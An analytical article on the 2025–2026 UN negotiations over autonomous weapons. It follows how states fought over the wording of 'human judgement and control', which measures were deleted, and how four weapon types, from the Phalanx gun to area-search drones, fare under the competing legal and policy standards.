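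In the December 2025 draft, the chair moved the phrase on human judgement and control from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair said the phrase belonged with the specific obligations. After the move, the draft no longer presented human judgement and control as something the law already requires, which made the phrase easier to attack as a new legal standard.

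According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, two more drafts followed on 5 June and 7 July 2026, before the final session. By July the phrase was simply "human judgement and control", and the chair had made clear that it did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. In the final session, he showed delegates "additional suggestions" that changed the order to "control and human judgement". A separate paragraph covered context, including the operational situation and the capabilities of the weapon system as a whole.

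Israel was among the states that wanted the reversal. In a United Nations transcript of the debate, it argues that presenting "human judgment and control" as a single concept strongly suggests ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, choose its settings and plan the mission. Britain gave a different reason, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs and that the essential thing is to keep the judgement human. Japan also supported the new order. Hankyoreh 21 counts the United States among the states that got "human control" removed from the text, which would be consistent with the American argument from 2018 that control is only a means.

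Pakistan objected that "human" now applied only to judgement, so a reader could conclude that a machine might control itself. It pointed out that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". It also wanted the word "judgement" to come first, because people decide what the law requires before they use control to carry it out. Norway called even "human judgement and control" a major concession. It wanted to keep human control in the text partly because people must be able to apply their judgements to the weapon as well as make them.

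A timer or a fence can control a weapon when nobody is watching it, as Britain says, but somebody has to set the timer, as Pakistan points out. The two sides were closer than the argument over word order suggests, because the chair's new version also stated that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly". Greece accepted the reversed word order because of this clarification, and Colombia also thought it made clear that control should be human.

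### Whether one judgement before launch is enough

The rest of that sentence caused more trouble. It allowed human beings to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use would comply with IHL. The commander on the convoy road who launches a munition with no data link appears to meet this requirement, because he has studied the road and honestly concluded that the strike will be lawful, regardless of what happens there afterwards.

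Norway said a decision before activation is sometimes but not always enough, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan thought the word "provided" could make the commander's determination a substitute for control. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander complies even if he has no way to restrain the weapon.

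Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway instead read the proposal to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

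Norway's answer deals with most of Singapore's objection. A crew with seconds to react may have no opportunity to make a new judgement between one incoming missile and the next, so the rule would not require one. The rule would be stricter for the convoy munition, because the commander has no way of calling off the strike if a bus enters the road, even when there is still time to reconsider.

Israel wanted to weaken the sentence instead. It argued that IHL doesn't require a human determination for each use, and suggested requiring only that the use comply with the law. Any lawful attack would satisfy that wording, so it would add almost nothing. The US proposal, as Pakistan described it, was somewhere in between. Under it, people would give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon.

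States also disagreed about which law human control should uphold. Bangladesh, Panama and Pakistan wanted "international law, in particular IHL", so that human rights law and the rules on state responsibility would also be covered. Israel wanted IHL alone. The United States suggested "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict" for a neighbouring paragraph, which Norway thought meant much the same as the broader version.

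The chair presented the adopted report a week later. According to another United Nations transcript, he described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and added that the report specifies how people exercise both.

### What each measure would require of a commander

The paragraph on control has practical consequences mainly through the measures listed under it. The December 2025 draft contains five.

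The weapon must operate under **a responsible chain of command**, and a human must assess the legal obligations, particularly about what the weapon identifies, selects and engages. The convoy commander would need the authority to order the attack, and he or someone else in the chain would have to consider whether any strikes the munition might make would be lawful. He could ask a legal adviser but could not leave the question to the munition's estimate of how well a truck matches the profile. The draft adds "due regard for ethical considerations" without specifying any. Israel found this mixture of ideas confusing and in September wanted to keep only the first sentence of the measure.

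Under the draft, those responsible for using the weapon must be able to "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. On the convoy road, this could mean military cargo trucks only, ten minutes, two kilometres and no more than three strikes. The draft gives no figures. The ICRC noted in September that the measure sets no maximum area or time, and cited this as a reason not to weaken it further.

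The limit on the number of engagements was dropped. The chair's suggestions in the final session left it out, apparently because the broader term "scale of operation" covers it. Norway agreed that it does but wanted the limit restored because it gives concrete guidance. If a weapon must stop after a certain number of strikes until someone reauthorises it, the results are more likely to match what the commander intended. The ICRC and Nigeria also wanted the limit restored.

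A limit on the number of strikes makes little difference for a munition that destroys itself when it hits, because the commander already limits the strikes by deciding how many to launch. But a network with a launcher holding forty missiles could strike forty times within the agreed area and hours. If its first three strikes hit the wrong kind of truck, a limit of three would require someone to look before the fourth.

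**Under this measure, the weapon may not significantly change its mission parameters unless a person intervenes.** If the munition has found nothing after eight minutes, it may not double its search area on its own or start accepting vehicles that only roughly match the profile. The December draft mentions real-time learning as one way such a change could happen. Correcting the flight path for wind would be fine. The word "significantly" leaves some cases unclear, such as following a truck 200 metres past the boundary, and Acheson reports that the word worried some observers.

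By the final session, the exception covered changes that a human had executed or authorised. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL". Under that wording, the munition could extend its search into the next village as long as its strikes there were lawful, even though nobody had considered that village before launch.

It is unclear whether this measure survived. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions, but a United Nations transcript shows that hours before the adoption, Türkiye explained how it understood a paragraph 36D on mission parameters. Either the Group removed the measure that evening, or it kept some version and the magazine counted the rewording as a deletion. The second seems more likely, since Türkiye said states had already agreed the paragraphs it was discussing.

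**Timely deactivation.** The draft requires that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. Because of the "or", a commander does not need to be able to call off a strike. The munition without a data link would meet this requirement if a timer disabled it after ten minutes, although the timer would not protect a bus that arrived in the fifth minute.

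The last measure limits the weapon to a defined area and to "military objects". The ICRC treats this as its restriction to military objectives by nature, but the wording is looser, and a state could argue that a civilian bus is a military object while it carries soldiers. The restriction was already missing from the July draft, and the ICRC asked unsuccessfully for it to be restored. The limit on area partly preserves the idea of a perimeter.

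### "Prohibited", "must" and "should"

The December draft uses verbs of different strength, and most of its detailed rules use the weaker ones. It *prohibits* three things: using autonomous weapons that are unlawful by their nature or cannot comply with IHL, using them when people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires, and attacking civilians with them. States *must* ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents that may involve violations. But the draft says only that they *should* take the five measures above, test the weapons, train their users and conduct legal reviews.

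The central sentence has none of these verbs and states only that human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance. A commander who ignored this sentence would not clearly have broken a rule, though he might well break IHL as a result. A later line states that the prohibitions, requirements and measures "must be taken into account" in design, development and use, but the commander could satisfy this by considering a time limit and deciding against one.

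In September, Bangladesh worried that expressions such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. Pakistan wanted the measures to be mandatory and said they were not "a menu from which states may select according to convenience". The ICRC considered all the measures necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It also pointed out that two of the measures already require only that a user *can* do something, such as deactivate the weapon.

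Israel, by contrast, read the list as a set of practical tools that may help in some circumstances, and said that the United States and South Korea read it the same way. It proposed saying that the measures "can include, where appropriate, the following". Canada also thought the measures were neither obligatory nor cumulative.

The chair got the Group past the disagreement, without resolving it, through an opening line that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway called this "quite clever", and Pakistan could accept it as long as nobody made the measures expressly optional. When the chair presented the result, he called control and human judgement a "requirement" and the items listed under it "relevant measures".

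One rule, on legal reviews of new weapons, became stricter. In the December wording, states only "should" conduct these reviews, but Türkiye's statement before the adoption lists the paragraph on them among those that use "must". Türkiye added that each state would follow its own existing obligations, so the change may make little difference in practice.

The elements are material for a future instrument and create no new legal obligations. Until states agree on that instrument, "must" has legal force only where it repeats a rule that already binds them.

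### What states deleted in the final week

In August the ICRC said states should keep parts of the July draft, including the prohibition on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, the paragraph on human judgement and control, and the requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By 4 September the Group had reworded the control paragraph and, according to Hankyoreh 21, deleted the other two provisions.

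The deleted prohibition would have been the most useful of these to a commander, because it specified when not to launch. The United States objected that it duplicated the rule that autonomous weapons must comply with international law. Israel objected to the word "anticipated". It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before the attack, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. Austria said it could not understand the concern, since the clause had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law.

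The American and Israeli arguments contradict each other. If the clause was redundant, as the United States argued, the law already prohibits using a weapon with unforeseeable effects, and deleting the clause changes nothing. If Israel is right, the clause went beyond the law. By deleting it, the Group avoided choosing between these views, so there is still no agreement on whether the convoy commander may launch a munition that sometimes behaves in ways nobody can explain.

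The requirement of predictability has a stranger history. The December draft did not contain it, and Acheson reports that some observers wanted the earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability back. It was in the June draft, and in September it disappeared again. Russia, India and Israel said that the meaning of terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" was unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, as Hankyoreh 21 recounts:

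- *Predictability* means reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.
- *Traceability* means recording, preserving and reconstructing its inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- *Explainability* means understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.

These definitions are clear enough to test a weapon against. An official could check whether the convoy munition stores the image that made it dive. Britain thought "traceable" overlapped with "explainable" and preferred to use only "explainable", according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that, and Australia and Singapore supported adding a word such as "adequately" or "sufficiently".

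That qualifier would have resolved Türkiye's objection, and the definitions would have resolved the complaint about unclear terms, so there is no obvious technical reason for deleting the whole requirement. Italy had defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements, because people who understand how a system reaches its results can identify and correct its biases. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group Peacemomo, who followed the meetings in Geneva, told the magazine that it will now be harder to trace what went wrong after an accident.

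Part of the idea remains, since the chair said that the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Testing can provide some of this understanding. If the munition has hit the right kind of truck in 500 varied trials, its commander has a fair idea of what it will do on a similar road. But if it then hits a bus, an investigator may not be able to work out why from the trials, and the deleted words would have helped the investigator do so.

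The Group also dropped a duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Not all supporters of strong rules will regret losing the December version, which let states keep such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. One observer wanted the paragraph removed because of this exception, which was borrowed from the treaty banning cluster munitions. Ukraine asked whether the duty was meant to resemble the absolute bans on weapons of mass destruction. Australia could accept it if a future negotiation settled the exceptions.

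A rule on reviewing modified weapons was also deleted. Ukraine had opposed merging it with the rule on new weapons, because a state could review a munition once and later replace the software that chooses its targets. Britain wanted to keep the rule but apply it only to "material" changes. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a study for a Dutch research institute, calls for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. It also finds that the adopted text places few direct obligations on the companies that develop these weapons.

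The table compares the December draft with the adopted report. "Apparently kept" means the element was still under discussion in the final week and is not among the deletions Hankyoreh 21 found.

| Element | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with a human legal assessment | Should | Apparently kept |
| Effects that people can anticipate and control | Should | Apparently kept |
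| Limits on target types, duration and area | Should | Apparently kept |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Should | Deleted |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the weapon | Should | Accounts differ |
| Timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | Should | Apparently kept |
| Restriction to military objects | Should | Deleted before July |
| Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Prohibited | Deleted |
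| No making or transferring of weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Shall | Deleted |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Absent, but in the June 2026 draft | Deleted |
| Legal review of new weapons | Should | Must |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Should | Deleted |

### How the participants judged the result

In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". He acknowledged that the text was no delegation's preferred outcome and that each had made difficult concessions, but said this was "not a loss". He saw agreement on any substantive text between states with such different positions as part of the achievement.

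Austria was more critical. Its delegate said the ambition of the outcome was "quite below our expectations", because important paragraphs had been deleted and a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Spain had complained during the session that it was not sensible to request deletions at that stage. Still, Austria considered the common understanding "no minor feat" and wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiations.

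Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress of the talks but is a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

The criticism and the praise are compatible. A text that every party accepts, including Russia and the United States, is a better starting point for negotiations than a stronger one that some of them reject. But to get that acceptance, the Group gave up some of the rules that would have been easiest to check, such as the limit on engagements and the traceability requirement.

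### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken this position, including 66 parties to the treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is just over half of the 128 parties.

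The main opponents, including Russia and the United States, still argued that existing law was sufficient and opposed new binding instruments, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it would work towards a new mandate for the Group but wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussions. Austria warned at the same meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues.

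By the time the conference met from 16 to 21 November, more than 90 states wanted to start negotiating a legally binding instrument. Løvold reported that Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and under the consensus rule that objection was enough to prevent negotiations. The Group's new two-year mandate is therefore to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal force is still undecided.

The Group now has to work on an instrument, which goes further than the forum for discussions that Russia wanted. It still falls short of what Austria wanted, because two more years of drafting could end in a political declaration. In that time, states could restore the restriction to military objectives and the ban on unforeseeable effects, but any one state can block these changes or a decision to make the result binding.

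## Four weapons judged under each standard

The three standards differ less when applied to actual weapons than they seem to in diplomatic statements. The four weapons judged here are a ship's defensive gun, a munition that attacks radars, a drone that finishes its attack after losing contact with its pilot, and a drone that searches an area for anything resembling its target.

The general test used here for meaningful human control is Article 36's set of elements (information, a timely human decision, predictable technology and accountability), and the stricter test is the ICRC's proposed bans and limits. The American verdicts are what Directive 3000.09 would imply if the Department of Defense bought the weapon.

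### A ship's gun in automatic mode

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, a warship's last defence against missiles that have got past its other weapons. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it fires at anti-ship missiles and aircraft at 4,500 rounds a minute and carries 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of firing. In manual mode, the system recommends firing and a sailor fires the gun. In automatic mode, its computer selects the threat and opens fire, though an operator can override it.

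The crew therefore makes its main decision when it switches the gun to automatic, perhaps before any missile is in sight. It cannot sensibly wait much longer, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers its last five kilometres in about 17 seconds. The crew controls the gun's mode and how long it stays in that mode, but not each burst. An inspector could compare the ship's orders with the traffic around it at the time, and read the records of test firings.

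All three standards accept using the gun to defend a crewed warship against missiles. The use satisfies meaningful human control because almost nothing civilian approaches a warship the way a missile does, so the crew can foresee what the gun will hit. The American directive exempts the gun from senior review because an operator supervises it while it defends a crewed ship against urgent attacks. The Geneva definition covers the gun because it could shoot down an aircraft with people aboard, but the crew can limit its use and switch it off, in line with the agreed measures.

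The current version of the Phalanx can also engage helicopters, drones and fast surface craft. Small boats are a harder case because a fast boat might belong to smugglers or fishermen. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's product page, mentions control stations that let operators visually identify targets before engagement. A crew that let the gun fire at boats without looking would not have meaningful control, because the crew would not know what the gun was shooting at. The American exemption from review might still apply, since it depends on whether the attack is urgent and the ship has a crew, not on how easily the gun could mistake a civilian for an attacker. The crew would still have to use the gun with appropriate care.

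### A munition that searches for radars

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition for destroying air defences. Its manufacturer, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget" in the brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), and says on its website that an army can launch it without knowing where the target is. Palladyne AI, an American company that advertises the munition, gives its maximum mission time as nine hours.

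Before launch, the commander decides where the Harpy will search and which radar signals it will treat as hostile. He does not choose the particular radar. After a strike, an investigator could read the launch order and the list of signals, but would find it harder to establish what the commander knew about the buildings next to the radar. If he did not know where the radar was, he probably knew little about those buildings.

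A radar signal is a much better basis for a target profile than the outline of a truck, because civilian objects rarely emit the signals of an air-defence radar. The ICRC lists military radars among the military objectives by nature that autonomous weapons could attack under its proposals. But a correct match doesn't show whether civilians are nearby, and an enemy may have parked a mobile radar beside a block of flats after the Harpy took off.

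The legal dispute about timing matters most for a weapon like the Harpy. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining whether the object is a military objective, and confirming that the weapon will hit that object. A Harpy commander can do much of the first three steps for a class of radars, but nobody can do the last until the munition has found a particular radar. Sari concludes that a commander cannot fully fulfil the duty when he activates such a weapon. Sari also points out that the proportionality assessment depends on verification, since a commander cannot weigh the harm around a target he has not yet identified.

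The ICRC would require the commander to complete these judgements before launch. He could do so only if he understood the surroundings and every radar that might match would be a lawful target throughout the flight. If Sari is right, the duty continues during the flight, when a commander without a data link can do nothing more. Under either reading, a nine-hour search over inhabited country is difficult to defend.

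Whether use of the Harpy meets the standard of meaningful human control depends on how well the commander can foresee the surroundings of any radar it might find. Article 36's elements could permit a short search of a remote area with known air defences. The ICRC's proposed limits would also rule out any area with civilians in it.

The American directive would classify the Harpy as autonomous because the operator selects only a class of targets. It would need senior review because nobody supervises it and it is not defending a base or a ship. Officials could approve it, since the United States has cited enemy radar signals when explaining how a commander can exercise judgment in advance.

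The Geneva text covers the Harpy for the same reason, which is that the munition chooses its own target within a class. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye takes the view that control need not be constant and direct. On that reading, a commander could comply by limiting the targets, area and duration of the search, if those limits let him adequately anticipate its effects.

A designer could give the commander more control. IAI sells a smaller version of the Harpy, the Mini Harpy, with both a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps a person in the loop. The Mini Harpy can also attack targets that emit no signal. A person in the loop is more useful for those targets because the commander cannot rely on a radar signature.

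### A drone that finishes the attack by itself

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot during the final approach. Both sides have therefore used drones with software that can finish an attack without the link. The pilot flies by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks that object in the camera image and steers the drone into it.

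The pilot chooses the target very shortly before impact. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it hits about 18 seconds later. If his unit keeps the video, an investigator can see exactly what he saw when he marked the target, which is probably better evidence than the Harpy commander could offer.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives Ukraine as an example of a battlefield that autonomous weapons have reached. Some drones there may well qualify, but this one does not meet any of the definitions, because a person has selected the target. Under the American directive, it would be semi-autonomous and need no senior review. The Geneva definition excludes it because the person carrying out the attack has determined the specific target. Supporters of meaningful human control also have little reason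 to object, since the pilot has looked at the target and knows roughly what will happen in the next few seconds. He cannot respond if a child runs up to the vehicle, but the same is true of a soldier who has fired an unguided rocket.

These verdicts depend on the software staying with the object the pilot marked. Suppose a military truck passes behind some trees and a civilian truck comes out first. If the software stops tracking or flies the drone to the last known position, it has not selected a new target. If it locks on to the next truck it detects, it has replaced the pilot's target with one it selected itself, and the confirmation in Sari's fourth step no longer holds. A drone designed to do this has an autonomous mode, so it would need senior American review unless an exemption applied, and the Geneva definition could cover it.

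People are harder to track than trucks, and easier to mistake for one another after a moment out of sight. According to Sari, the Norwegian military manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. If a drone's link has failed and it then loses a soldier behind a wall, the pilot cannot identify him again. In the safest design, the drone would abandon the attack, even though this would waste some drones.

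### A drone that searches for vehicles or people

The last weapon is a drone that flies over an area, using a camera to find and attack anything that matches a profile, such as a type of military vehicle or a person. It works like the convoy munition, except that its commander has not picked out a convoy.

Armies' current use of such weapons is less certain than their use of the other three. The most frequently cited case is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A United Nations panel of experts described a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that this does not establish that the munition carried out the whole target selection process on board. He considers full onboard selection unrealistic for now, but treats searching an area for vehicles of a chosen type as the standard example of autonomous target selection. A weapon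 can therefore be autonomous in the relevant sense even if it performs only the last part of target selection.

The commander chooses the target profile, area and duration before launch, and the drone's software then picks the individual vehicle or person. Investigators could examine the settings and test results, and the image that triggered the strike if the drone sent or stored it. The traceability requirement that the Geneva experts deleted would have helped such an investigation.

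For vehicles, meaningful human control again depends on what else is in the area. A ten-minute search of a closed military road could pass Article 36's test, but a six-hour search of a district with ordinary traffic would not. The ICRC's limits would exclude both searches unless the area contained no civilians or civilian objects. The American directive would require senior approval, and the Geneva text would allow a search if those responsible could adequately anticipate and limit its effects.

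The standards disagree when the target profile represents a person. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would ban the weapon, however small the area it operates in. The ICRC cites the difficulty of recognising surrender or injury. It also worries that police forces might use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. These last two concerns apply even on a battlefield with no civilians, because they arise from the weapon's existence rather than from a particular attack.

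American officials could approve the same weapon after a senior review. The Geneva text does not ban it either. A strict reader could argue that nobody can adequately anticipate the effects of a weapon whose targets may surrender at any moment, but the states that adopted the text have not agreed on that.

### What a larger search area does

An illustrative calculation shows why limits on area matter. Suppose the drone searches a circle for military trucks. Each square kilometre contains on average 0.5 civilian vehicles that look like the target, and the drone wrongly matches 1% of them to its profile. The expected number of wrong matches is

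π × radius² × 0.5 × 0.01

A circle with a radius of 5 km covers 78.5 km² and contains about 39 look-alikes, so the expected number of wrong matches is 0.39. With a radius of 1 km, the area is 3.1 km² and the expected number is about 0.016. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is about one in three in the large circle and one in sixty in the small one. The drone is equally accurate in both cases, but a commander who shortens the radius from 5 km to 1 km reduces the expected number of wrong matches by a factor of 25.

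These figures describe a single quick look at the area, but more civilian vehicles drive in during a longer search. Say 40 new look-alikes enter the large circle every hour. After four hours the drone has examined about 199 look-alikes, and the expected number of wrong matches is 2.0. The small circle has a fifth of the perimeter, so with similar traffic about eight would enter every hour. After four hours the expected number of wrong matches there has risen to 0.34, nearly as high as for the quick look at the large circle. A tight limit on area is therefore much less effective without a tight limit on time.

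The chance of a wrong strike can be lower than the chance of a wrong match, because a drone with one warhead can strike only once and may find a real target first. If the large circle contains one military truck that the drone always recognises, and the drone comes across vehicles in random order during its quick look, it has about a 17% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle instead. If the truck has already left, the chance rises to about 32%, and any strike is a mistake. Old intelligence therefore makes the weapon more dangerous even if the weapon and the traffic stay the same.

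These numbers don't determine whether the attack is lawful, because international humanitarian law sets no permitted number of wrong matches and countries describe the certainty they require differently. According to Sari's survey, Norway's manual requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. An 83% chance of hitting the right truck would meet Norway's standard but might not meet France's. Sari thinks looking for a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and the risk from misidentification.

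The duty also requires a commander to do everything feasible, but not to guarantee a result. A commander who took every feasible precaution may have acted lawfully even if his drone hit the wrong vehicle. But if he could easily have checked the road for buses and didn't, he may break the law even when the expected number is 0.016. Proportionality requires a separate judgement, since a correctly matched vehicle may be parked next to a school.

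Finally, the 1% rate has to come from tests, and it may not hold in the field. If testers measured it in clear weather and the real rate in fog is 5%, the quick look at the large circle would produce about 2.0 expected wrong matches instead of 0.39. An enemy could also make the tested rate meaningless by disguising its trucks as civilian ones.

### Where the verdicts agree

| Weapon | Last human decision | Meaningful human control | American standard | Geneva text | Deciding fact |
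|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic, against missiles | Switching it to automatic, with a chance to stop it | Passes | Passes without senior review | Covered, passes | Civilian objects rarely resemble incoming missiles, and the crew supervises |
| Harpy | Setting the area and radar signals before launch | Passes only for a narrow search; the ICRC would also exclude areas with civilians | Could pass after senior review | Covered, can pass with limits | The commander knows the type of target but not the individual radar |
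| Drone that loses its link | Marking the target shortly before impact | Passes | Semi-autonomous, passes without senior review | Outside the definition | The software stays with the marked target |
| Search drone, vehicles | Setting the area and profile before launch | Passes only for a narrow search; the ICRC would also exclude areas with civilians | Could pass after senior review | Covered, can pass with limits | How many look-alikes may enter the area during the search |
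| Search drone, people | Setting the area and profile before launch | The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would ban it | Could pass after senior review | Covered, no specific ban | The profile represents people |

The standards agree on the Phalanx against missiles and on the drone that loses its link, even though nobody approves the gun's individual shots or can recall the drone. For the Harpy and the vehicle search, all three point to limits on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Article 36 (2025) recognised several core elements of meaningful control in the Geneva draft, including limits on target types, duration, area and scale. The American directive also requires limits on time and area.

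A reliable boundary, a timer and an understandable display on a search drone are useful under every standard, so engineers can build them without waiting for diplomats to choose between "judgment" and "control".

The biggest disagreement is over weapons that select people as targets, and better engineering would not resolve it. An American reviewer who rejected a drone with a 1% error rate might approve it at 0.1%, but the ICRC's proposed ban would apply at either rate.

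The ICRC would also keep the Harpy and the vehicle drone out of any area with civilians in it, while the American and Geneva standards leave room to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The ICRC's rule would sometimes prevent an attack that IHL permits, such as a strike on an isolated radar with one farmhouse at the far edge of the search area. But an outsider could check compliance much more easily, because an investigator can often establish that people were living in a search area but would struggle to prove that an official's judgment about them was not "appropriate".

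## Ambiguities in the wording and how states use them

Within a week of adopting the Geneva report, delegates described its central requirement in different words. According to a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the review conference, the United States praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment". Italy welcomed the recognition of "human judgment and control", a word order the Group had abandoned. France understood the report to reaffirm that humans exercise control over autonomous systems.

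Human Rights Watch had urged the Group to attach "human" to both nouns, as in "human control and human judgement", which would have settled this difference. The other open points are harder to resolve, and on some of them two states could accept the same text but disagree about whether a commander may launch the convoy munition at all.

### Which humans have to exercise control

Under the Geneva wording, "human beings" exercise control, and the weapon operates under a responsible chain of command. In the convoy road case, the human beings could be the operator who launches the munition, the commander who chose the road, or everyone involved from the designer onwards. If everyone counts, the designer's target profile, the testers' report and the commander's order might together count as human control even though nobody understood the attack as a whole.

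Israel comes closest to this broad reading, since it counts system design among the ways of exercising human judgement. In the September debate, Britain also warned the Group against focusing "too narrowly" on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life (United Nations, 2026). The United States objected to a phrase about "those responsible for the use" of the weapon, because they may not be the people who can limit its effects. The objection is fair, since an officer who closes the road to civilian traffic limits the munition's effects without having a say in its launch.

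Belgium gave an example of how the broad reading could go wrong. The draft measure on mission parameters allowed "a human" to authorise a substantial change, so the weapon could propose one to somebody working for the manufacturer, who could then approve it. Belgium wanted the text to specify a human operating the system. France later listed limits on changing mission parameters among the elements missing from the report, which suggests that the Group deleted the whole measure on the last evening.

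The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, also speaking for Utrecht University, suggested a better solution for the whole text, which was to require that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances at the time. The quoted phrase comes from existing law, so it already has an accepted meaning. It would cover the convoy commander and his planners but not the engineer. Other people could still help to limit the effects, as the United States wanted, without replacing the commander's understanding.

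The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control" and for personnel to take "appropriate care", but it also leaves open who makes the judgement about an attack.

### Once at launch, or again during the attack

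Türkiye stated its interpretation of the Geneva text on 4 September, hours before the Group adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It asked for the statement to be included in the meeting record and posted on the convention's website.

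The second part of the statement rejects a requirement for constant direct control, which very few states were demanding. Norway, Bulgaria, Denmark and the ICRC had all told the Group that such control is not always necessary. Sri Lanka came closest to demanding it, calling the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" that would let machines carry out attacks without active supervision. But it also acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at a compromise.

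Türkiye's statement leaves open the more important question of whether a single judgement at launch is enough. A commander who rejects constant control could cite the statement whether he accepts that he must sometimes reconsider after launch or believes that his duties end at launch.

Finland objected to the Irish proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", because every weapon reaches a point after which people can no longer abort the attack. It suggested deleting those words, and added that an autonomous weapon might be able to abort an attack by itself after that point. This could make some strikes safer, but only if the designer had foreseen the reason for aborting. For example, a munition that turns away when it recognises a red cross on a roof might still fail to recognise a column of refugees.

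Although the United States opposes a general standard of control, it responded to the worry about long gaps between judgement and effect. It proposed measures "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, to the extent feasible and as the law requires. The word "feasible" is a problem because an army can make cancelling a strike infeasible by buying munitions without a data link.

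A clearer rule would let people rely on a judgement only for as long as the information behind it is likely to stay accurate, unless they can still call off the attack. The commander who has watched a closed road could launch a munition that searches for ten minutes, but not one that searches for nine hours over villages he knows little about. Singapore's air defences would also comply, because the crew's information has to stay accurate for only a few seconds.

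### What "appropriate" and "context" allow

The 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. The adopted text deals with context separately and allows indirect control. This answers, in general terms, the chair's 2025 question about whether control must always be direct. The text does not specify how weak indirect control can be before it no longer counts as human control.

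Context can change how people meet a fixed standard of control, or it can lower the standard itself. For example, the crew of a ship with a Phalanx relies on predictable targets instead of approving each shot, which changes only the means of control. An army that lowers the standard might argue that heavy jamming makes less human judgement "appropriate" than usual. Sri Lanka warned that militaries "could easily invoke operational context" to lower the threshold.

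Supporters of the term "context-appropriate" wanted different things from it. In a United Nations (2025) transcript, Sweden supported the term because it thought it captured both the need for meaningful human control and the need to adapt. Stop Killer Robots said that "appropriate" might mean the same as "meaningful", but noted that it could have a more specific meaning in some states' policies. Finland considered "context-appropriate" a "necessary caveat" wherever the text used the words "human control", as assurance that the control required would not be too strict.

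Finland would have preferred "context-appropriate human involvement", and told the Group that Britain had mentioned similar wording the day before. Britain had used this term in its 2022 policy on military AI, which allows either real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. "Involvement" is the weakest of the nouns, because a technician who loads a target profile is involved in the attack but might not control or judge anything about it. By September 2026 Britain had accepted "control and human judgment" and was insisting that the judgment stay human, a stronger position than its earlier term required.

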